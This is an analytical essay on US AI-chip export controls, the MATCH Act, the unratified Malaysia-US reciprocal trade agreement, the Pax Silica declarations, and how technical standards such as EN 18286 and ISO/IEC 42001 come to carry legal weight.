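The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have applied American licensing to AI chips almost everywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy chips without limit. BIS would presumptively refuse licences for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country would by default be limited to chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million.

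BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and so scores about 15,800. The default allocation for each country was therefore equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s.

Under the framework, a government could have increased its country's chip allocation, at most doubling it, by giving Washington satisfactory security commitments. Access to chips would have become a reward for agreements between governments. This never happened, because the Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

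American policy then loosened in one area and tightened in another. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that imposed new restrictions on data centres around the world. This type of rule can take effect before the public has commented, and this one took effect three days after filing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

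Chinese companies had been renting access to chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre "wherever located" if the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

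The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. If a data centre in Nairobi wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier would need an American licence to send the chips. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so if the data centre found a Chinese customer only after delivery, its owner or operator would have to apply for the licence. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

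BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted from those countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company could thus import chips for its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies.

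Governments have their own reasons to cooperate. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well its officials work with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its system. A Malaysian company's chances of buying chips now depend partly on Malaysian law, although these measures create no legal duty for Malaysia. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Malaysia has also promised the United States in a trade agreement to align its export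 controls.

The rule may go further than American law allows. BIS used to advise that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent its customers no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service sold by foreign companies, and BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now also says that supplying chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023, which will surprise many of the data centres concerned. A foreign operator might challenge the rule in an American court.

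### The MATCH Act's deadline for allies

Congress may soon remove some of the discretion that has spared Dutch and Japanese companies. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It targets DUV immersion machines such as the NXT:1980i, along with the facilities of five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), since amended, sets out the following procedure:

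1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials list the equipment and the factories that it covers.
2. American diplomats meanwhile ask allied suppliers to adopt matching controls, or others with "the same practical effect".
3. After 150 days, officials either certify that every allied supplier has done so or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. For the countries on that list, BIS must extend American controls to their equipment. Any controlled American content at all would be enough.

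Officials could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If an ally adopted the controls later, BIS could lift its own, but it would have to reimpose them if the ally then weakened its law. The Dutch parliament, for example, could still legally repeal Dutch controls, but American ones would replace them.

The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had replaced the original bill's ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first. If the defence bill becomes law in December, the deadline for allies will fall in May 2027, or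 in August with the extension.

ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Dutch government has lobbied hard against the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters reports. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

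Allies have won a dispute over US export controls before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. The European Community protested that international law gives a state no jurisdiction over people abroad merely because they hold its goods or technology. European governments told the companies to carry on, and a few months later Reagan withdrew the order.

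ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause a similar rupture, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, while chip machines matter mainly to a few companies. It also argues that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American jurisdiction by letting the United States use the FDPR against smuggling elsewhere. If this means legal acceptance, it is overstated, because tolerance alone does not create customary international law and the Dutch government now openly objects to this kind of jurisdiction. The commercial half of the argument is stronger, since ASML depends on American technology at least as heavily as Total depended on American banks when it followed US sanctions on Iran.

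### China's version

China has built a similar set of legal tools. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that strengthen the country's economic security powers, and an October 2024 regulation created an equivalent of the US Entity List.

The most ambitious use so far came in October 2025, when China's commerce ministry announced controls on some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in strong magnets. A company making magnets in Germany could need a Chinese licence to sell them to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The controls also covered some products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the FDPR covers products made with American technology. The ministry would individually review applications connected with the most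 advanced chips. Lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets, so Beijing could have interfered with ASML's supply of parts, as Washington can.

China's controls on foreign-made products were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them for a year in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met and agreed a trade truce. Within about a month, China had therefore announced and then suspended a licence requirement affecting countries that had no part in the dispute or the truce.

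On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so the Nairobi company could keep building its software with a published Chinese model. On this description, the draft resembles the American control list and licence requirement more than the FDPR.

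A company can also face conflicting laws. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing SMIC's machines to comply with the MATCH Act, it might violate Chinese law.

### Who complies

Large, well-known companies have mostly complied. TSMC gave up Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and ASML has delivered no EUV machines to China. Both companies depend on American technology and would find it hard to hide a violation.

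Much of the trade that undermines American policy has been legal. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are now thought to be in use in China. Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from factories that use these machines. China's DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled American investors in January 2025, on Nvidia H800 chips that BIS did not restrict until October 2023. These cases are evidence of large gaps in the rules rather than of foreign companies ignoring them.

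There is also plenty of evidence of evasion. In 2024 the analysis company TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. Another Chinese company, Sophgo, had apparently ordered chips of that design, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo too. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS in 2025, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because people outside the trade can see so little of it.

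The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations so far. But a reseller of this kind can pass chips on to a hidden buyer, and a small one with no American assets has little reason to fear a fine because BIS cannot collect it. The threat that makes ASML and TSMC comply is much less effective against a trader who can close one company and open another.

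Washington is therefore starting to use the chips themselves to enforce its controls. The defence bill is also set to include the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or another safeguard against diversion. According to Eastland, Nvidia has already announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for American audits. Those companies would accept the software as a condition of buying the chips, and American officials could then look for diverted chips in Malaysia without relying on Malaysian inspectors.

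## Can trade agreements and joint declarations turn US policy into obligations?

Malaysia promised to align its export controls with American ones in a trade agreement signed in October 2025. Such a clause could turn US policy into a treaty obligation, including policy not yet written, but the agreement never entered into force. The United States has also persuaded more than twenty governments to sign the Pax Silica declarations on AI supply chains, but these create no legal duties. For now, Washington presses Malaysia to keep its promises by threatening higher tariffs, which it can do without a treaty.

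### What Malaysia promised

In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on goods from most of the world, including 24 per cent on Malaysian goods, and governments began negotiating for lower rates. Malaysia obtained 19 per cent, and zero on goods that make up about 12 per cent of its exports to the United States, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. In exchange it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), the American name for a group of such deals.

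*Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, deals mostly with tariffs and ordinary trade barriers, but Section 5 concerns security. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia shall "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysian companies also must not "backfill" those controls by selling what American companies may not.

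Suppose BIS stops American companies from selling a certain chip-testing machine to China, and a company in Penang makes a similar machine without any American parts or technology. American law doesn't cover the Penang machine, since even the FDPR applies only where some American technology is involved. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would have to restrict exports of the machine under its own law, so that the Penang company could not take the sale its American rival had lost.

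The words "in force" could mean the controls that existed when the two governments signed, or whichever controls exist at any given time. The second reading is more natural, because BIS changes its rules so often that a duty to follow the October 2025 version would soon have been of little use to the United States. A lawyer for Malaysia could reply that the drafters mentioned future measures explicitly when they meant to include them. In Article 2.12, on border taxes and similar measures, Malaysia agrees to "endeavor to align" with measures that the United States "may adopt in the future".

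Article 5.1 clearly covers future measures. If the United States restricts imports from a third country and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security, it intends to notify Malaysia. Malaysia must then "adopt or maintain a measure with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree with the United States on a timeline for one. For example, if the United States restricted Chinese-made servers, Malaysia might have to restrict them too.

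No clause obliges the United States to follow Malaysian controls in return. Both governments must consent in writing to amend the agreement, but BIS alone could change what Article 5.2 requires of Malaysia by amending its own regulations. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have more protection under the European Economic Area agreement, because a new EU law binds them only after a joint committee on which they sit agrees to add it. If Malaysia had brought the ART into force, it would have accepted by treaty another state's power to make rules for it, which is a clearer case of legally recognised dominance than anything in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

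The agreement would also have slightly limited Malaysia's own AI rules. Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. A regulator could still demand the code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation.

### The Malaysian government's reply

Critics in Malaysia objected that the agreement gave away national sovereignty. The ministry answered in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Article 5.1 applies only if an issue affects the security or economic interests of both countries, that the two governments must first discuss it, and that any action would follow Malaysian law. It described Article 5.2 as an agreement to cooperate on sensitive goods, again subject to Malaysian law, and pointed out that Malaysia already controls such exports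 under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

The reply is partly right about Article 5.1, which refers to a "shared economic or national security concern" and to a timeline acceptable to both sides. But the article doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared, or explicitly require discussions first. The United States alone judges whether its measure is relevant to American security. The two governments could easily have disagreed about whether Malaysia had to act, and each would have had some support in the text.

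The ministry's case is much weaker on Article 5.2. Its summary leaves out the duty to align, which does not depend on any shared concern. Malaysia would carry out this duty "through its domestic regulatory process", so it could choose the statute and the procedure. It could not use that phrase to refuse altogether, because a state generally cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by pointing to its own law. The article's next paragraph, which covers companies on the US Entity List and sanctions lists, is looser. Malaysia would only have to cooperate, in a manner consistent with its domestic law, "with a view to restricting" dealings with them.

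Malaysia had begun to follow American policy on chips before it signed anything. In July 2025 it started requiring permits under the Strategic Trade Act for exports of American AI chips, when Washington was worried that such chips were reaching China through Malaysia. This supports the ministry's point that Malaysia has its own legal framework, but also suggests that the United States could get much of what it wanted without Article 5.2.

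The ministry said that without the agreement, Malaysia's exports to the United States, worth RM198.65 billion in 2024, would face the original 24 per cent tariff or a higher one. Economic pressure of this kind does not normally make a treaty void.

### Enforcement and exit

The ART has no tribunal. If Malaysia had ratified it and then let the Penang company make its sale, the United States could have acted "in accordance with applicable domestic law", after seeking consultations "when practicable". In effect, the United States would have judged the breach itself and chosen the penalty. Malaysia would have had the same right, but a Malaysian tariff would damage the American economy far less than an American tariff would damage Malaysia's.

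The agreement also did not guarantee the 19 per cent rate. Article 7.4 lets each party impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, to protect its economic or national security, or "for other similar reasons". Malaysia would have had a continuing duty to follow American export controls in return for a tariff rate that the United States could raise whenever it decided that one of these reasons applied.

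Either side could leave on 180 days' notice. The United States could also terminate the agreement and restore the 24 per cent tariff if Malaysia made a new trade deal with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations failed. Malaysia would therefore have risked the tariff's return by signing some agreements, most obviously a new deal with China, although the ministry correctly stressed that the clause gave Washington no veto over them.

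### After the tariff ruling

The agreement was to enter into force 60 days after the two governments notified each other in writing that they had completed their legal procedures, but this never happened. After the domestic backlash, Malaysia did not ratify it, and in December 2025 a new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, signalled that he wanted to renegotiate.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the reciprocal tariffs, does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Malaysia had made its concessions to reduce a tariff that now had no legal basis. On 16 March Johari declared the ART "null and void", which no other country with such an agreement had done. Fulcrum reports that he seemed to retreat the next day, saying Malaysia had not heard from the United States about a cancellation. According to the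 risk-analysis company RANE, neither side had issued a formal written notice ending the agreement.

"Null and void" is a doubtful legal description. The court decided what an American statute allows the president to do, and its ruling did not cancel an agreement between two governments. Fulcrum notes that the clauses on economic security did not rest on the emergency-powers statute and arguably remain intact. These clauses remain in the text, but they don't bind Malaysia because the agreement has never entered into force. At most, Malaysia has the weak duty of a signatory, which it could end by making clear that it will not ratify.

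The United States then rebuilt its tariffs under other laws. It first imposed a global tariff of 10 per cent under a provision that limits such tariffs to 150 days. In July it replaced this with tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices it finds unreasonable. Goods from sixty economies, including Malaysia, now face tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent because USTR concluded that those economies do too little about forced labour. Importers have challenged these tariffs too, and the Court of International Trade has yet to rule.

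On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed a second set of Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, this time for excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed rate for Malaysia is up to 18 per cent. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that it could rise to 25 per cent if USTR is not satisfied with the outcome of consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the ART.

The next day, Johari, the minister who had called the agreement void, relied on it. He said he had reminded the Americans that Malaysia signed before anyone else and that "you promised us a 19% tariff rate", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. He wants the total tariff, including the forced-labour tariff, to stay at or below 19%. This would be a difficult legal argument even if the agreement were in force, because Article 7.4 allows extra tariffs against unfair trade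 practices, but it may still help him in negotiations. USTR does not expect to set the final rate before the first quarter of 2027.

Both governments now invoke an agreement that binds neither of them. Malaysia would face a tariff seven percentage points higher if it disappointed USTR than if it satisfied it. Its exports to the United States, excluding semiconductors, came to about RM142 billion in 2024, and seven per cent of that is roughly RM10 billion a year. The real sum would be smaller, because the proposal exempts many other goods as well as semiconductors. The pressure to keep the promises in the ART is still considerable, but it comes from US influence rather than law. A licence rule of November 2026 also restricts chip exports to Malaysia, whatever happens to the agreement.

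### The other agreements

By March 2026 the United States had signed ARTs with eight governments: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026). It also had looser framework agreements with several others, including India and Vietnam.

Supply Chain Dive compared the US agreements with Guatemala, El Salvador and Argentina. Of the three, only Guatemala's has a clause on rival deals like the one in Malaysia's agreement. Guatemala's clause is limited to free trade agreements with a "non-market economy", a term American trade law applies to China. Malaysia's is broader, because it covers a deal with any country and depends on "essential U.S. interests", which the text does not define. When the comparison appeared, the agreements with Guatemala and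 El Salvador had been signed but were not yet in force.

Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) describes how the November proposals treat governments with and without an agreement. The table shows some examples.

| Economy | Reciprocal trade agreement | Proposed tariff | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Signed October 2025, not ratified | Up to 18% | Up to 25% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
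| Cambodia | Signed October 2025 | Up to 18% | Up to 25% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| Indonesia | Signed February 2026 | Up to 18% | Up to 25% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| Taiwan | Signed by March 2026 | Up to 15% | Up to 25% if commitments are unsatisfactory |
| Singapore | None | Up to 20% | 10% if it reaches one |
| India | Framework only | Up to 25% | 17% if it reaches one |
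| Vietnam | Framework only | Up to 35% | 20% if it reaches one |

None of these tariffs is in effect yet, and it is unclear from the notices exactly how they would combine with existing tariffs. But USTR has openly linked the rates to the agreements, with a lower rate for governments that sign and a higher one for those that sign but then fail to satisfy USTR.

VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports the economist Geoffrey Williams's argument that Malaysia weakened its position by turning from trade liberalisation towards protectionism after the court's ruling. He may prove right when USTR sets the final rates, but the proposed rates so far show no sign of a penalty. Malaysia faces the same proposed rate and the same higher alternative as Cambodia and Indonesia, which never declared their agreements void.

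### The wording of Pax Silica

The United States has taken a different approach with richer allies. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and to reduce partners' dependence on China. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

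A document signed by governments is a treaty only if they meant to bind themselves in law, and the best evidence of that is usually the wording. The signed text attached to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) consists of sentences in which the signatories "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". It has no provisions on ratification, entry into force, breach or withdrawal. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) correctly calls it nonbinding.

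The phrase "complementary actions" appears in both the declaration and the Malaysian agreement, where it is the title of Article 5.1. Under the ART, Malaysia "shall" take such actions once the United States has notified it of a restriction. In the declaration, the signatories "intend" to cooperate more closely, including by "taking complementary actions as appropriate". American officials seem to have wanted much the same thing from both groups of partners, but they accepted a statement of intent from the Pax Silica signatories, and each government may judge what is appropriate.

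Even the political language seems to have become milder before the signing. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a version in which the signatories would build "only" trusted information networks, free from the control of "entities of concern". Neither wording appears in the Japanese ministry's copy or in the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The stricter version may have been an American draft. A government that signed the milder text has not even made a political promise to keep Chinese equipment out of its networks.

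The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June 2026. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) describes the signature as "committing to working with global partners" on AI and supply chain security, and presents it as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. Jacob Helberg, the American official who created Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Soft law can accommodate this disagreement because neither side has to settle what the text requires.

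### AI regulation and the American AI stack

At a summit in June 2026, 35 economies endorsed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which addresses AI regulation more directly than the original declaration. In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment for "secure and trusted" AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is stronger than the text. The statement does not mention strict regulation and contains no request to repeal laws, so Brazil's senators could have endorsed it and still voted for their AI bill.

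The signatories also plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI service. The United States has its own export scheme, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, and federal agencies can support the selected packages with finance and diplomacy. A foreign ministry or company that buys a package would take on contractual duties to the sellers but no treaty obligation, and American export controls would still apply to the chips. Because replacing the package later could be expensive, the programme may do more than the joint statement to keep other countries within reach of American rules.

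### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 some Pax Silica members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. These ten make up well under half of the Pax Silica membership, and the EU is not among them.

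The document's signatories "declare our common understanding" that protecting sensitive AI technologies is essential to economic security, which is a statement of shared opinion. They also reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each government's policies remain its own. Press accounts nonetheless made the document sound like a treaty. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* called it an international agreement, and Business Today reported that it commits signatories to stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of these technologies.

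The most practical part is a plan for working groups. The five proposed so far would cover pro-innovation policy frameworks, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and the security and resilience of advanced AI. Officials who meet regularly may well end up with similar rules, as the OECD's members did with their standards, but their governments would still have to enact those rules at home.

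### What members gain

The most concrete prospect is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila in the Philippines. The State Department announced a $250 million fund for Pax Silica in March 2026, and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs will start in Panama. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but finds few tangible outcomes so far, and reports that the partnerships with private companies in the Philippines are not yet final.

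Membership of Pax Silica does not protect a country from American tariffs. Singapore signed the first declaration and faces a proposed tariff of up to 20 per cent, while Malaysia, which has stayed out, faces 18. Most of Southeast Asia has made a similar calculation to Malaysia's, according to *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026). Bilateral deals offer these governments investment and market access without publicly aligning them with Washington. Only Singapore and the Philippines had signed the declaration by July.

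The Pax Silica declaration also does not guarantee access to American AI. It says signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, but it does not bind the United States or the weaker members. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds. It gave no warning and later reversed the decision. India, which had joined Pax Silica four months earlier, could ask for reassurance that this would not happen again, but it had no legal claim.

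No government has yet clearly changed its AI rules because it signed one of these texts. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties about a month after the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration, but the Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed. The declaration therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, though American pressure may have played some part in it.

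## How do voluntary standards and common practice become law?

Like the Pax Silica declarations, technical standards create no legal duties. They are usually voluntary documents on how to build, test or manage a product or process. But standards become law quite often. A legislature can attach legal benefits to following one, as the EU has done for AI since October 2026. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have also promised to base many of their product rules on international standards, although no government has yet won a case about AI on this ground. Common practice can also become binding as customary international law, but only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Companies that follow foreign AI rules to save money do not meet that test.

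### How the AI Act uses standards

Article 17 of the AI Act will require the Nairobi company to run a quality management system for its recruitment software, with written procedures for design, testing and data. The Act leaves open how thorough these procedures must be. Harmonised standards supply the detail, in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
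2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The national bodies collect public comments and vote.
3. Commission officials compare the result with the Act. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The company may ignore the standard, but it would then have to persuade the German authorities that its own procedures were good enough. A small firm that did this to save money would be taking a risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

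The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the European Commission published its reference. The Commission had explained in February, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, that a standard has no legal effect until its reference is published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called EN 18286 a harmonised standard in July.

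The other standards are late. A presentation from the Council of the EU shows that they were originally due in April 2025 and that the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still open for comment in July 2026, and those on bias and data quality would not reach that stage until September. A company that adopts EN 18286 is now presumed to comply with Article 17 but must work out for itself how to meet the other requirements, though the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

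To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some AI drafts to skip the final vote if the national bodies approve them at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then deal with the comments in the next edition. EN 18286 went through a final vote, but with a later standard, an engineer could report a fault on time and still see the faulty version become part of EU law.

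Countries outside the EU also adopt European standards. CEN's members include the national standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia, which normally have to publish each European standard as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. BSI, the British body, has issued EN 18286 as BS EN 18286:2026. British companies do not have to follow it at home, because the AI Act is not British law. BSI can send experts to the drafting committee, but under a 2022 EU regulation, only the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries can make the final decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

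### ISO/IEC 42001 and the American framework

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage its AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it follows the standard.

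CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards unchanged, and iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists considering the ISO/IEC AI committee's standards as part of their joint committee's work. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been the quickest way to cover Article 17, but the European Commission ruled it out because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which for a company can include uncertainty about its own profits or reputation, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. The two overlap, though, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess their systems' effects on individuals and society. Even so, a certificate under it gives the Nairobi company no presumption of compliance in Germany.

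The AI Risk Management Framework, which the American agency NIST published in January 2023, has no legal status in the EU either. It groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST does not certify anyone against it. But American legislatures can give it legal force. A 2025 Texas law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

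If Kenya's parliament passed a similar defence tied to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, NIST could change the effect of Kenyan law by editing that document. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and the Kenyan defence would then depend on the edited text. Kenya could avoid this by citing a dated edition, as the EU does with EN 18286:2026. A later edition of that standard will give companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission accepts it.

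### How Peru used a food standard against the EU

Governments negotiated the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to stop one another from using product rules as disguised protection. When a member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 requires the member to use the standard "as a basis for" its regulation, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. WTO members owe one another this duty by treaty, even though the standard itself is voluntary for companies and no parliament ratified it.

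The leading case is *EC–Sardines*. A 1989 European regulation let companies sell only *Sardina pilchardus*, a species that lives mainly around Europe's coasts, as preserved sardines. Peru tinned a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes food standards for two UN agencies, had a voluntary standard that reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species but allowed twenty other species to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru's exporters could use such a name under the Codex standard but not in Europe.

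Peru complained in 2001, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favour in September 2002. The EU argued that its regulation predated the 1995 trade agreement, but the judges held that Article 2.4 also covers existing rules. The EU argued that Codex members had not adopted the standard by consensus, but the judges found that the agreement does not require consensus. The EU also said that it had used the standard as a basis, since both texts reserved the plain name for the same fish. The judges replied that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts, and the EU was banning names that the standard allowed.

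The EU could still rely on the exception, and it argued that European consumers expected "sardines" to mean one species and that other uses would mislead them. The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so, because a label naming the region or species would prevent the confusion. In 2003 the EU amended its regulation to allow "sardines" together with a species' scientific name. The concession was small, but Peru could not have won it by threatening to close its own market.

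### Could an AI standard have the same effect?

If Kenya complained that the EU should have accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, it would first have to show that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade applies, and that agreement covers only goods. A medical scanner containing AI is plainly a good, but the Nairobi company's customers use its program over the internet, which may make it a service. The WTO's agreement on services gives international standards much less weight. The EU notified other WTO members of its draft AI Act under the technical barriers agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought that the agreement might cover at least part of the Act.

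The standard must also come from an international body open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the Appellate Body rejected a standard because countries needed an invitation to join the organisation that set it. ISO and IEC would probably pass this test. NIST's framework would fail because one government wrote it, as would European standards because CEN is a regional body.

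Kenya would then need to show that the texts conflict. If the EU only requires more than ISO/IEC 42001 does, the EU could say that it used the standard as a basis and added to it. It could also argue that the standard covers how organisations are managed, not products.

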